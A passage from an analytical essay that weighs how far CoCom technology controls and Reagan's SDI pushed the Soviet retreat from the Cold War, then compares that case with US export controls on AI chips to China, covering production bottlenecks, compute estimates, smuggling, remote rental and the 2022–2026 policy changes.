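| Growth of GNP (%) | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Budget deficit (% of GDP) | 2.4 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11 |
| Balance of payments in hard currency ($ billion) | +0.6 | −2.3 | −0.7 | −3.7 |

The growth in 1986 came from a good harvest. None of these figures separates the effect of technology controls from that of cheap oil or bad planning. Denial probably made Soviet industry less productive, especially in electronics, but there is little evidence that it caused the economic crisis.

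### Technological inferiority and the decision to retreat

The evidence that Soviet leaders feared falling behind is much better. In October 1986, a week before meeting Reagan at Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo that another round of the arms race would be "beyond our capabilities" and that the Soviet Union would lose it. He thought Japan and West Germany might soon add their strength to America's.

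Some generals shared Ogarkov's worries about electronics. Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy chief of the General Staff, recalled a plan for a crash programme in microelectronics like the one that had produced Soviet nuclear weapons. But the Soviet economy, which had grown quickly in the 1950s, was close to stagnant by the 1980s. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made about 170 times as many.

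Brooks and Wohlforth tested whether economic pressure or new ideas changed Soviet policy by looking at officials who disliked Gorbachev's ideas. If the ideas were decisive, these hard-liners should have wanted a very different policy. Many resisted particular concessions but accepted the general retreat. Valery Boldin, Gorbachev's chief of staff, who later joined the August 1991 coup against him, blamed the Soviet technological lag partly on a lack of access to world markets. Marshal Dmitry Yazov recalled agreeing in 1985 that defence had left nothing for investment.

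In December 1987 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, gave US Secretary of State George Shultz a similar explanation. He said that his country was in trouble and could not stay isolated, which was why it had accepted "such a lopsided deal on INF". This testimony links isolation to a concession unusually directly, but it comes from Shultz's memoirs, and Akhromeyev was trying to improve relations with the Americans.

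English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objected that this account favoured economic causes and neglected Gorbachev and the reformers around him, who called their approach "new thinking". Brooks and Wohlforth answered him in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, including on whether hard-liners had an alternative to retreat.

English's objection has some force. The Politburo was already discussing Soviet decline in 1980, but Leonid Brezhnev and his next two successors mostly tried to limit the cost of existing policies. Gorbachev escalated the war in Afghanistan before he ended it, and did not begin his boldest cuts until 1988. Brooks and Wohlforth see these years as an ordinary delay between noticing a problem and acting on it. But if the same problem led earlier leaders to keep existing policies and later ones to retreat, the leaders'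 beliefs probably affected at least the timing of the retreat.

The hard-liners' acceptance of the retreat is also weaker evidence than it looks. Boldin and Yazov gave their interviews in the late 1990s, when they already knew the outcome. The historian Westwick points out in *The strategic offense initiative?* (2008) that Gorbachev had also cleared out the Defence Ministry in 1987, so some likely opponents had lost their jobs.

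Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, argues that any explanation must put nuclear weapons at the centre. Brooks and Wohlforth give them a smaller role. In their view, the Soviet arsenal made retreat safer, because Gorbachev could give up Eastern Europe without exposing his country to invasion, but it did not create the wish to retreat.

Fear of technological inferiority very likely helped persuade Soviet leaders to change course. CoCom deserves only part of the credit, since it caused only part of that inferiority. But the controls also gave Moscow a reason to seek better relations, because Soviet officials understood that the West would relax the controls only if Soviet foreign policy became less threatening. In 1989, Gorbachev told workers in Kiev that his foreign policy was opening the way to wider economic cooperation. This incentive may be the most convincing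 explanation of how denial helped end the Cold War, although Moscow began its retreat without any firm promise of Western technology in return.

### What SDI was and why it worried Moscow

On 23 March 1983 Reagan called for research that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed Star Wars, explored lasers, particle beams and other ways of destroying missiles in flight, many of them based in space. A planning team proposed spending $25 billion on research over five years. SDI's first chief scientist, Yonas, recalls in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that by 1986 the programme had few if any technical achievements.

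A defence in space would depend on fast computers and good sensors, so if Moscow had tried to match SDI, it would have been competing in the technologies where denial hurt it most.

Even a poor missile defence could be dangerous to the Soviet Union, and a Soviet leader might think it made an American first strike more tempting. A defence that could stop 300 warheads would stop only 5 percent of an attack with 6,000. But if the United States struck first and left the Soviets with 400, the same defence would stop three-quarters of their reply.

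Soviet officials also feared that the new weapons could attack targets on the ground, which, according to Westwick, is why they called them "space-strike weapons". In June 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that lasers could carry out a first strike almost instantly. American physicists advised the State Department in 1986 that such attacks were possible but that nuclear missiles would be far more effective. Reagan made the same point at Reykjavik. Gorbachev had already written that neither side could rely on the other's good intentions.

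### The first Soviet reaction

Much of the evidence on how Moscow responded comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig used them to reconstruct what Soviet officials did as well as what they said.

The Soviets immediately accused Reagan in public of trying to take away their ability to retaliate, but they did little behind the scenes at first. The VPK held about 20 meetings in the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig found none that he could link to SDI. In August Moscow proposed a ban on space weapons and stopped testing anti-satellite weapons, but it had been seeking such a ban before Reagan's speech. A commission led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov later concluded that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

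Soviet weapons designers were more enthusiastic, because they could use SDI to win support for their own projects. But they did not yet treat SDI as something entirely new. In November 1984, for example, the government approved an anti-satellite missile for the MiG-31 fighter in response to a similar American missile that the US Air Force had tested two weeks earlier. The American missile was not part of SDI.

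### The programmes of 1985 and 1987

By the summer of 1985 the defence industry had put together a much larger proposal, which the government approved that July as two research programmes, D-20 and SK-1000. Two more followed in 1987, when officials had turned to cheaper ways of defeating an American shield:

| Programme | Approved | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| D-20 | July 1985 | Ground-based missile defences for Moscow, other important sites and missile silos |
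| SK-1000 | July 1985 | Space-based missile defences and weapons against satellites |
| Protivodeystviye ("Counteraction") | August 1987 | Missiles that could survive an attack and get through a defence |
| Kontseptsiya-R ("Concept R") | Mid-1987 | Weapons against American satellites, launched from the ground or from aircraft |

The 1985 programmes were the closest the Soviets came to matching SDI. They aimed to have the technology for a layered missile defence ready by 1995, in case the Soviet Union needed one, but the government did not commit to building the system.

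Most of the projects were older than SDI. The Moscow defences went back to the 1970s, and SK-1000 included nearly every Soviet satellite and space rocket then in development, as well as the Mir space station. Podvig thinks the industry bundled them together to make their funding more secure.

He concludes that the Soviet response to SDI probably put no measurable strain on the economy. Few projects were new, and most never got beyond research on paper. He judges the scale of the effort from hardware and flight tests because Soviet cost figures are unreliable. This method could miss some research spending, but his findings are good evidence against the idea that Moscow bankrupted itself trying to copy SDI.

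The 80-tonne Skif-DM spacecraft shows how Soviet priorities changed. Soviet engineers had been working on a laser to attack satellites since 1976. In 1985 the government ordered them to launch a test version as early as 1986, although the laser was not ready. After the Reykjavik meeting, Soviet leaders worried that testing weapons in space would undermine their campaign against space weapons. In February 1987 officials cancelled the experiments that looked like weapons tests. The spacecraft flew that May but failed to reach orbit, and by September work on its successor had stopped.

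### Cheaper ways through a shield

On 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures to SDI. The resulting plans would make missiles harder to hit, mostly using technology that Soviet factories already had.

Lasers in space would have the best chance of destroying a missile while its engines were firing, before it released its warheads and decoys. Soviet engineers could shorten that time by fitting faster-burning engines. A hypothetical laser that needs five seconds per missile could destroy 60 missiles if their engines burn for 300 seconds, but only 20 if they burn for 100. The United States would then need three times as many lasers to destroy the same number of missiles.

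A missile could also spin to spread a laser's heat around its surface. If a wide beam lit the missile from one side, each point on the surface would be in the beam for only half of each turn and would face the laser directly for just an instant. On average, it would receive 1/π, or about 32 percent, of the heat that the most exposed point on a non-spinning missile would receive. The laser would have to shine for about three times as long to do the same damage, or longer if heat-absorbing material covered the missile.

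Soviet designers also studied giving each SS-18 missile eight second stages, so that one target would become eight while the engines were still burning. They estimated that this would reduce the missile's carrying capacity only slightly.

The Soviets put the cost of Kontseptsiya-R at about 5 percent of D-20's and less than 1 percent of SK-1000's. The comparison with D-20 is more useful, because SK-1000 included many space projects unrelated to missile defence. Neither comparison includes Protivodeystviye, whose missile upgrades could have cost much more if the Soviets had built them.

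The Soviet Union did not deploy any of Protivodeystviye's countermeasures, which officials had designed in case arms talks failed or the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Podvig argues that the plans still mattered because they gave Soviet leaders the confidence to reduce their missiles without first stopping SDI.

### From Geneva to the INF Treaty

If SDI forced Soviet concessions, Moscow should have been willing to pay for limits on it. The negotiations went as follows:

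| Date | Event | Soviet position on SDI |
|---|---|---|
| November 1983 | Soviets leave the arms talks after American missiles arrive in Europe | Not the reason for leaving |
| November 1984 | Both sides agree to new talks | Talks must include space weapons |
| November 1985 | Geneva summit | Gorbachev presses Reagan to give up space weapons |
| October 1986 | Reykjavik summit | Deep nuclear cuts only if SDI stays in the laboratory |
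| February 1987 | Gorbachev offers a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles | No limits on SDI required for that treaty |
| December 1987 | INF Treaty | Treaty signed without limits on SDI |
| 1989 | Talks on long-range missiles continue | Moscow stops making a treaty depend on SDI |

Podvig doubts that SDI brought the Soviets back to the talks in 1984, as its supporters sometimes claim. Soviet negotiators had long believed that neither side could safely reduce its missiles while the other was free to build defences. They also returned with essentially the same positions they had held in 1983. If they had been desperate to stop SDI, they would presumably have offered concessions.

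At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish all nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine SDI research to the laboratory. One American official counted him repeating this demand 20 times on the last afternoon. Reagan refused, and Gorbachev withdrew his offers.

The Reykjavik summit is the best evidence for SDI's influence, but it supports both sides of the debate over whether SDI helped end the Cold War. Gorbachev offered far-reaching cuts in nuclear weapons on the condition that the United States limit SDI, so he clearly took the programme seriously. But he wanted the cuts anyway, and the dispute over SDI stopped him and Reagan from agreeing on them.

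The INF Treaty is harder to explain as a concession to SDI. It abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, which fits Akhromeyev's description of a lopsided deal. But Moscow got no limits on SDI in return. The treaty eliminated the fast Pershing II missiles that Moscow feared, which gave it a strong reason to sign whether or not SDI existed.

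In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, urged Gorbachev at a Moscow forum to stop insisting on limits to SDI before signing an arms control agreement. Gorbachev dropped the condition within weeks, but Westwick doubts that one man could have changed the policy so quickly. Podvig attributes the change to Soviet countermeasures against SDI, though the government did not approve those programmes until that summer. But officials had already described many of the countermeasures in a January memo, so Gorbachev could have known that the Soviets had an answer to SDI.

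Westwick also shows that the Soviets kept trying to limit SDI in the talks on long-range missiles for another two years after 1987, and that Gorbachev was still warning about attacks from space in May 1988. Confidence in countermeasures may have been enough for a treaty on missiles in Europe, but not for one on missiles that could reach the United States.

Podvig concludes that SDI complicated arms control and was not decisive in ending the Cold War. It created another obstacle to the arms cuts Soviet leaders wanted and strengthened officials who benefited from confrontation. It also encouraged work on new missiles. One project, a gliding warhead designed to evade American defences, flew twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in 2004 and presented it as an answer to a later American missile defence.

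### What SDI's defenders answer

Defenders of SDI can reply that it only had to frighten the Soviets, not to work or even cost them much. The historian John Lewis Gaddis wrote that SDI "may well have pushed them over the edge" towards reform. Yonas found some support for this in what military advisers told Gorbachev before Reykjavik. They said the Soviet Union was four or five years behind in research on space-based defences and that the Americans were aiming for a shield that would let through at most 0.1 percent of missiles. They also expected full-scale development of X-ray lasers and similar weapons in the late 1990s.

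These warnings were far more alarming than the Velikhov commission's findings. They fit Gorbachev's fear of a new arms race and help explain why he fought so hard over the word "laboratory". But many of his advisers wanted money for similar weapons, which gave them an interest in exaggerating the American threat. Their warnings could have pushed him towards a Soviet Star Wars as easily as towards disarmament, and he had approved research on such a system in July 1985.

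Later testimony about SDI's role conflicts. Genrikh Trofimenko, a leading Russian specialist on the United States, said that 99 percent of Russians believed Reagan's insistence on SDI had won the Cold War. His claim is at best evidence of Russian opinion, not of why Gorbachev acted. Velikhov called the idea that SDI caused the Soviet collapse a "historic injustice", and the space scientist Roald Sagdeev called it "nonsense". Both had argued against SDI at the time and had reason to play down its success. An official from Soviet military intelligence claimed that nobody had considered a practical response, but the Kataev papers show that this is wrong. Oleg Baklanov, who ran much of the Soviet arms industry, thought SDI was a bluff that Gorbachev had used as an excuse to surrender.

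A better argument for SDI is that Reagan's refusal to trade it away eventually made Gorbachev drop his demands. Gorbachev did drop them, but they were meant to restrain a programme that Soviet engineers had told him they could defeat cheaply. Reagan's firmness may have won better terms for the United States while losing the much larger cuts discussed at Reykjavik.

Lazzari thinks SDI gave Gorbachev one more reason to negotiate, alongside the economic crisis, domestic politics and other Western policies, but that Gorbachev would most likely have tried to end the Cold War without it. This fits the evidence better than the claim that SDI forced him to negotiate. But Lazzari may still overstate how much SDI encouraged negotiation, since it was also Gorbachev's main reason for refusing a deal at Reykjavik.

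## How chips and China today differ from the Soviet case

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips used to train and run AI models, and to the machinery for making those chips. A few companies control the hardest steps in production, so the chips should be easier to withhold than most goods on CoCom's lists. But China has customers, engineers and competitive firms that the Soviet Union lacked.

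### The hardest steps

An AI chip combines logic, the silicon that does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough for the logic to keep calculating. Chipmakers mark out the transistors with lithography machines, which shine patterned light onto the silicon. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, so the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines.

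Each EUV machine costs over $100 million, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), and one that Intel installed in 2024 weighed 165 tons. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have acquired its first in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure.

SMIC therefore uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and riskier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI and computing power, estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre. Taiwan's TSMC fits 224 million with the process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

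China is also short of HBM, whose leading suppliers include Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea. Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) reports that no Chinese company was making it in volume by late November 2026, though Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to present a design with twice the density of data connections in the Korean companies' current products. Soviet engineers could often design or copy a chip years before their factories could make it reliably, so a design is weak evidence that China can supply the memory.

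These bottlenecks make denial easier. American officials approved the sale of ball-bearing grinders in 1972 partly because the Swiss sold similar ones, but a chipmaker that ASML turns away has no other supplier of EUV machines. A 165-ton EUV machine would also be much harder to hide than the VAX computers that smugglers sent through front companies in South Africa, and the buyer would have to run it without ASML's engineers.

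### China's own lithography machines

China has progressed faster with DUV machines than some forecasters expected. In July 2026 ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), citing The Information, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started mass-producing immersion DUV machines, the most advanced type that China can use. SMIC and two other Chinese chipmakers were due to receive the first machines that year. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production only in the mid-2030s.

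The forecast could still prove right about commercial scale. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) described a move towards limited deployment, and *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) put Chinese output at five lithography machines a year, against ASML's 130. The new machines would help protect SMIC if foreign governments cut off its supply of DUV equipment, but they would not let it print patterns as fine as those EUV can produce.

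China is much further from building an EUV machine. The Shanghai startup Langdao Silex recently showed a prototype EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. But the light source is only one part of a lithography machine, and experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable machine within a decade. One suggested that Beijing was publicising such prototypes to persuade the United States that its restrictions were pointless.

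### Computing power in bulk

A Soviet design bureau could learn a great deal from one smuggled chip, but a Chinese company training a leading AI model needs tens of thousands of chips working together. Denying China AI chips therefore mostly means limiting how much computing power, or compute, it can assemble.

Analysts count compute in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's. Epoch AI used this measure to compare Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with Nvidia:

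| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip | about 0.6 | about 3.9 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each does about a seventh as much work on average. Its total compute is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the high end of the estimate. Comparing peak speeds also overstates Huawei's share, because its less mature software leaves more of the hardware idle.

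Huawei's best chip in 2026 is about four years behind Nvidia's by this comparison, and Epoch AI expects a lag of three to four years until at least 2030. The CIA estimated a similar Soviet lag in microprocessors, but the performance gap is larger now because AI chips improve faster. The group expects Nvidia's chips to be about 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027. By the lead-time formula, a gap of that size with a lag of three to four years implies that performance doubles every 9 to 12 months.

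SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is more optimistic about Chinese factories. It forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 silicon wafers a month on its advanced lines in 2026, enough for tens of millions of logic dies a year if it made nothing else. The two estimates are compatible because a finished AI chip also needs memory. About half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips probably use memory slower than HBM, and another third depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

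Smuggling still matters, but only in bulk. *Diversion and resale*, one of the studies listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, but less than 3 percent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2026 alone. Smuggling can therefore make a large difference to Chinese companies without bringing China's total compute close to America's.

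Smuggling on this scale can show up in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But enforcement can also fail on a large scale. By the end of 2024, a shell company working with Huawei had illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to AI Frontiers.

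China needs chips in large quantities, which makes denial easier overall because officials can let a few through without losing much. But stopping any one sale would not be decisive. Every extra shipment adds to China's capacity, and enforcement can achieve at most partial success.

### A stronger industry and a larger market

Chinese chipmakers have commercial customers who can pay for better products. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The forecast is based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and other Chinese technology companies. Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market has collapsed.

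This makes denial harder over time. Soviet chip factories made too few chips to learn quickly from their mistakes, and their managers could lose money by innovating. Huawei has to satisfy customers who run some of the world's largest internet services, and the restrictions protect it from its strongest foreign rival while it learns. For now, it can't meet demand. Huawei admitted the shortfall in September, even as it brought forward its next chip for training AI models by three quarters (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

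The Soviet Union also hardly ever gained foreign chip engineers, whereas Galeev and Sastry point out that Chinese employers have recruited specialists from ASML and TSMC, as well as graduates of leading universities around the world. These recruits bring practical knowledge that cannot be learned by studying a finished chip. They cannot bring ASML's suppliers, so recruitment probably helps China more with running a chip factory than with building an EUV machine.

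China is also better at absorbing technology than the Soviet Union was. Lind and Mastanduno argue that Chinese firms are innovating with restricted technology, whereas Soviet industry struggled even with technology it had bought legally. Their example is Huawei, which recovered from American sanctions in part by developing its own products, including an operating system for phones.

But China wastes some of its compute. In 2025 AI Frontiers cited media reports that up to 80 percent of the country's AI chips might be unused, partly because state-owned companies ran their data centres badly. The Soviet Union had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all compete for the same IBM computer. China is trying to coordinate its local governments better, so the waste may shrink.

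### Retaliation

The Soviet Union sold gas and oil to the West but little that a chip factory needed. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, lasers and many electronic devices. If it stopped exporting them, it could disrupt Western manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI. That gives American allies and American companies a reason to oppose stricter controls.

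On 17 November 2026, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted with its latest rules.

Retaliation would also hurt China. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain as the American one. Both governments can therefore do serious damage. This makes denying technology to China riskier for Washington than denying it to the Soviet Union was, but it also gives Beijing a reason not to retaliate.

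### Renting computers abroad

A Soviet institute that wanted to use an American mainframe had to get the machine into the Soviet Union, whereas a Chinese company can rent AI chips in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia. It uploads its data and programs over the internet, trains a model there and downloads the result. Because the chips never enter China, customs officers have no shipment to China to inspect.

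The US government moved to restrict this in November 2026. According to *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 经济观察报, overseas data centres now need a licence to supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries. Those already doing so have 90 days to adjust. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

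Remote access makes denial harder because the customer can hide behind a subsidiary or a foreign partner. ChinaTalk therefore argues for "know your customer" checks like those banks carry out. But a rented chip is easier to control than a smuggled one in one respect, because the owner can measure how much the customer uses and switch off access at once. CoCom's safeguards for Soviet mainframes tried to achieve similar control by sending Western representatives into the computer room, but nobody could easily take back a machine once it had arrived. A trained model poses the same problem because the customer keeps it after the rental ends.

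### Open models and civilian chips

Some developers publish the weights of their AI models, the numbers adjusted during training, for anyone to download. Training is often very expensive, but users can run these open-weight models without repeating it. The closest Soviet comparison is the IBM software that ran on Ryad computers, but IBM did not make that software available to everyone.

Export controls can do little to restrict a model that is already public. China is also a leading publisher of such models, so some of this technology flows from China to the West. By October 2025, Chinese open-weight models were starting to run on Chinese chips, and companies had trained a few of the models on those chips, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025).

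Users still need chips to run open models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, restricted access to its online service in 2025 after releasing a popular model, presumably because it lacked the compute to meet demand. Open models therefore weaken controls meant to keep knowledge from China more than they weaken controls that limit how many people or machines can use AI at once.

Another difference is that AI developed mainly as a commercial technology. The Chinese armed forces can draw on a large civilian industry, which the Soviet armed forces lacked. A chip used to recommend videos can also help train a model to recognise ships in satellite photographs, and US officials cannot sell it freely to video companies while withholding it from the military. Denying chips to the military is therefore harder, because it requires restricting much more civilian business than the military purpose would suggest.

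### What a one-year lag amounts to

AI software can improve much faster than the chips it runs on. The testing organisation METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks.

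If a rival is a year behind, the leader's time horizon has doubled 12/3.6 times in the meantime. The gap is 2^(12/3.6), or about tenfold. A leading model that can complete 27-hour tasks would face a rival's model that can complete tasks of about 2.7 hours. The table compares this with chips whose performance doubles every two years:

| Lag | Gap in AI time horizon | Gap in chip performance |
|---|---|---|
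| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 1.4-fold |

At that rate, a chipmaker would have to be more than six years behind for the performance gap to reach tenfold. The AI figure is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with different assumptions and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. A change of that size would put the one-year gap between 8- and 13-fold.

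However, a lag in chips doesn't necessarily lead to an equal lag in AI models. In mid-2025 Chinese models scored about as well as American ones on standard tests, according to AI Frontiers, although Chinese chips were years behind. Developers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, renting better ones abroad or finding more efficient methods.

A tenfold gap in task length would not give a country ten times the military power either. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with answers that a computer can check, while a general's decision about where to send reserves has no such answer. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are also self-contained, while most human projects lasting months require people to work together. Models do worse when the work depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom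 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI models can perform much worse in ordinary work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Armed forces would presumably want a higher success rate before trusting a model with weapons.

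Armed forces also have to build a model into their equipment, test it and train people to use it. If that takes American forces three years and Chinese forces two, a one-year Chinese lag in AI models disappears by the time the systems enter service. As with missile computers, extra ability adds little once a model can reliably do its job, such as spotting a tank in a photograph.

Hacking is the most likely exception. It is mostly software work, attackers can often tell at once whether an attempt has succeeded, and they don't need to wait for a factory to build a new weapon. A country with more chips could also run many copies of a model against different targets, so both a better model and more compute could give it an advantage soon after the model was ready.

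## Which lessons carry over to denying AI chips

Lind and Mastanduno expect the US controls on AI chips to repeat CoCom's failures. Galeev and Sastry think CoCom broadly worked but also warn against expecting much from its modern counterpart. US policy has changed direction several times since both pairs wrote.

### US controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to send China advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed slower chips, the A800 and H800, to stay within the limits. A year later officials extended the limits to those chips, and Nvidia designed another, the H20. Lind and Mastanduno trace the policy to August 2025, and ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) covers the later decision to sell China the more powerful H200.

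| Date | Decision | Effect on the controls |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New chip thresholds; licence rules for 43 more countries | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Limits on HBM and 24 more types of chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Halt to H20 sales | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Return of H20 sales | Looser |
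| December 2025 | Trump's agreement to H200 sales | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for remote access and for chips sent to five more countries | Tighter |

Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply the foreign branches of Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, restated this rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which suggests that some exporters had missed or ignored it.

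President Biden's last major rule, in January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. That May, President Trump's officials announced they would not enforce it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) found that officials had still not replaced the rule a year later.

In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued the rule on chips rented abroad, which also formally withdrew most of Biden's rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement applies when a data centre provides companies based in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score on this measure is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. A Chinese start-up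 can still rent a modest cluster abroad without a licence, but training a leading model takes far more chips.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

The Trump administration reportedly let H20 sales resume in return for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. About two weeks later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that someone could track the chips or switch them off remotely (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia denied that the chips had such "backdoors".

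The peak speed of Nvidia's H200 chip is more than six times the H20's. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. From January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, officials judged such sales case by case instead of refusing them by default. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) capped a product's shipments to China at half of its shipments to American customers. Chinese buyers also had to screen the chips' remote users.

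The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could allow up to a million H200 chips. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so a million would provide more computing power than the 880,000 H100-equivalents Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

Actual sales were much smaller. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation (Hopper) in the third quarter of 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

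### How many chips have smugglers delivered?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) first counted the cases in indictments and press investigations. These pointed to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. The paper's central estimate, which allows for undetected smuggling, is 660,000.

SemiAnalysis later estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that would be enough power for about 1.1 million H100s. This is within Epoch AI's range, but the two estimates may cover different periods, and newer chips do more work with the same power.

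In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. On 3 December 2026 senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling. Three days earlier the company had promised to make smaller cloud companies verify who was using its chips and where, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Nvidia also said it would support efforts in Congress to limit chip transfers.

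### Effects on Chinese AI developers

The clearest effect of the controls is on China's chip factories. AI Frontiers argued in July 2025 that if SMIC had been able to buy EUV machines from 2019, it would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. But the US commerce secretary expected Huawei to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, compared with the about one million slowed-down Nvidia chips that China legally imported in 2024.

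The effect on AI models was much weaker, at least until mid-2025. AI Frontiers concluded that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models but might have made it harder to offer them to many users. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. One expert cited by Lind and Mastanduno estimated that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. The controls therefore raised the cost of training a model but did not prevent it.

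This is weak evidence about what a strict embargo would do. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 for much of 2023 and the H20 after that, while a shell company was obtaining millions of chips from TSMC for Huawei. Nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited access to Nvidia's best chips, or with no access at all.

China also fell behind as a supplier to other countries. AI Frontiers found only one announced deal to install Huawei's AI chips abroad. It was for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted it.

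### Controls tend to widen

Biden's officials promised a "high fence" around a "small yard", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the number of controlled technologies always grows under such a policy. They point to three pressures that also affected CoCom: civilian and military industries share technology, presidents use controls to punish unrelated behaviour, and politicians accuse each other of weakness. In 2023, for instance, Washington restricted six Chinese aerospace companies after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States.

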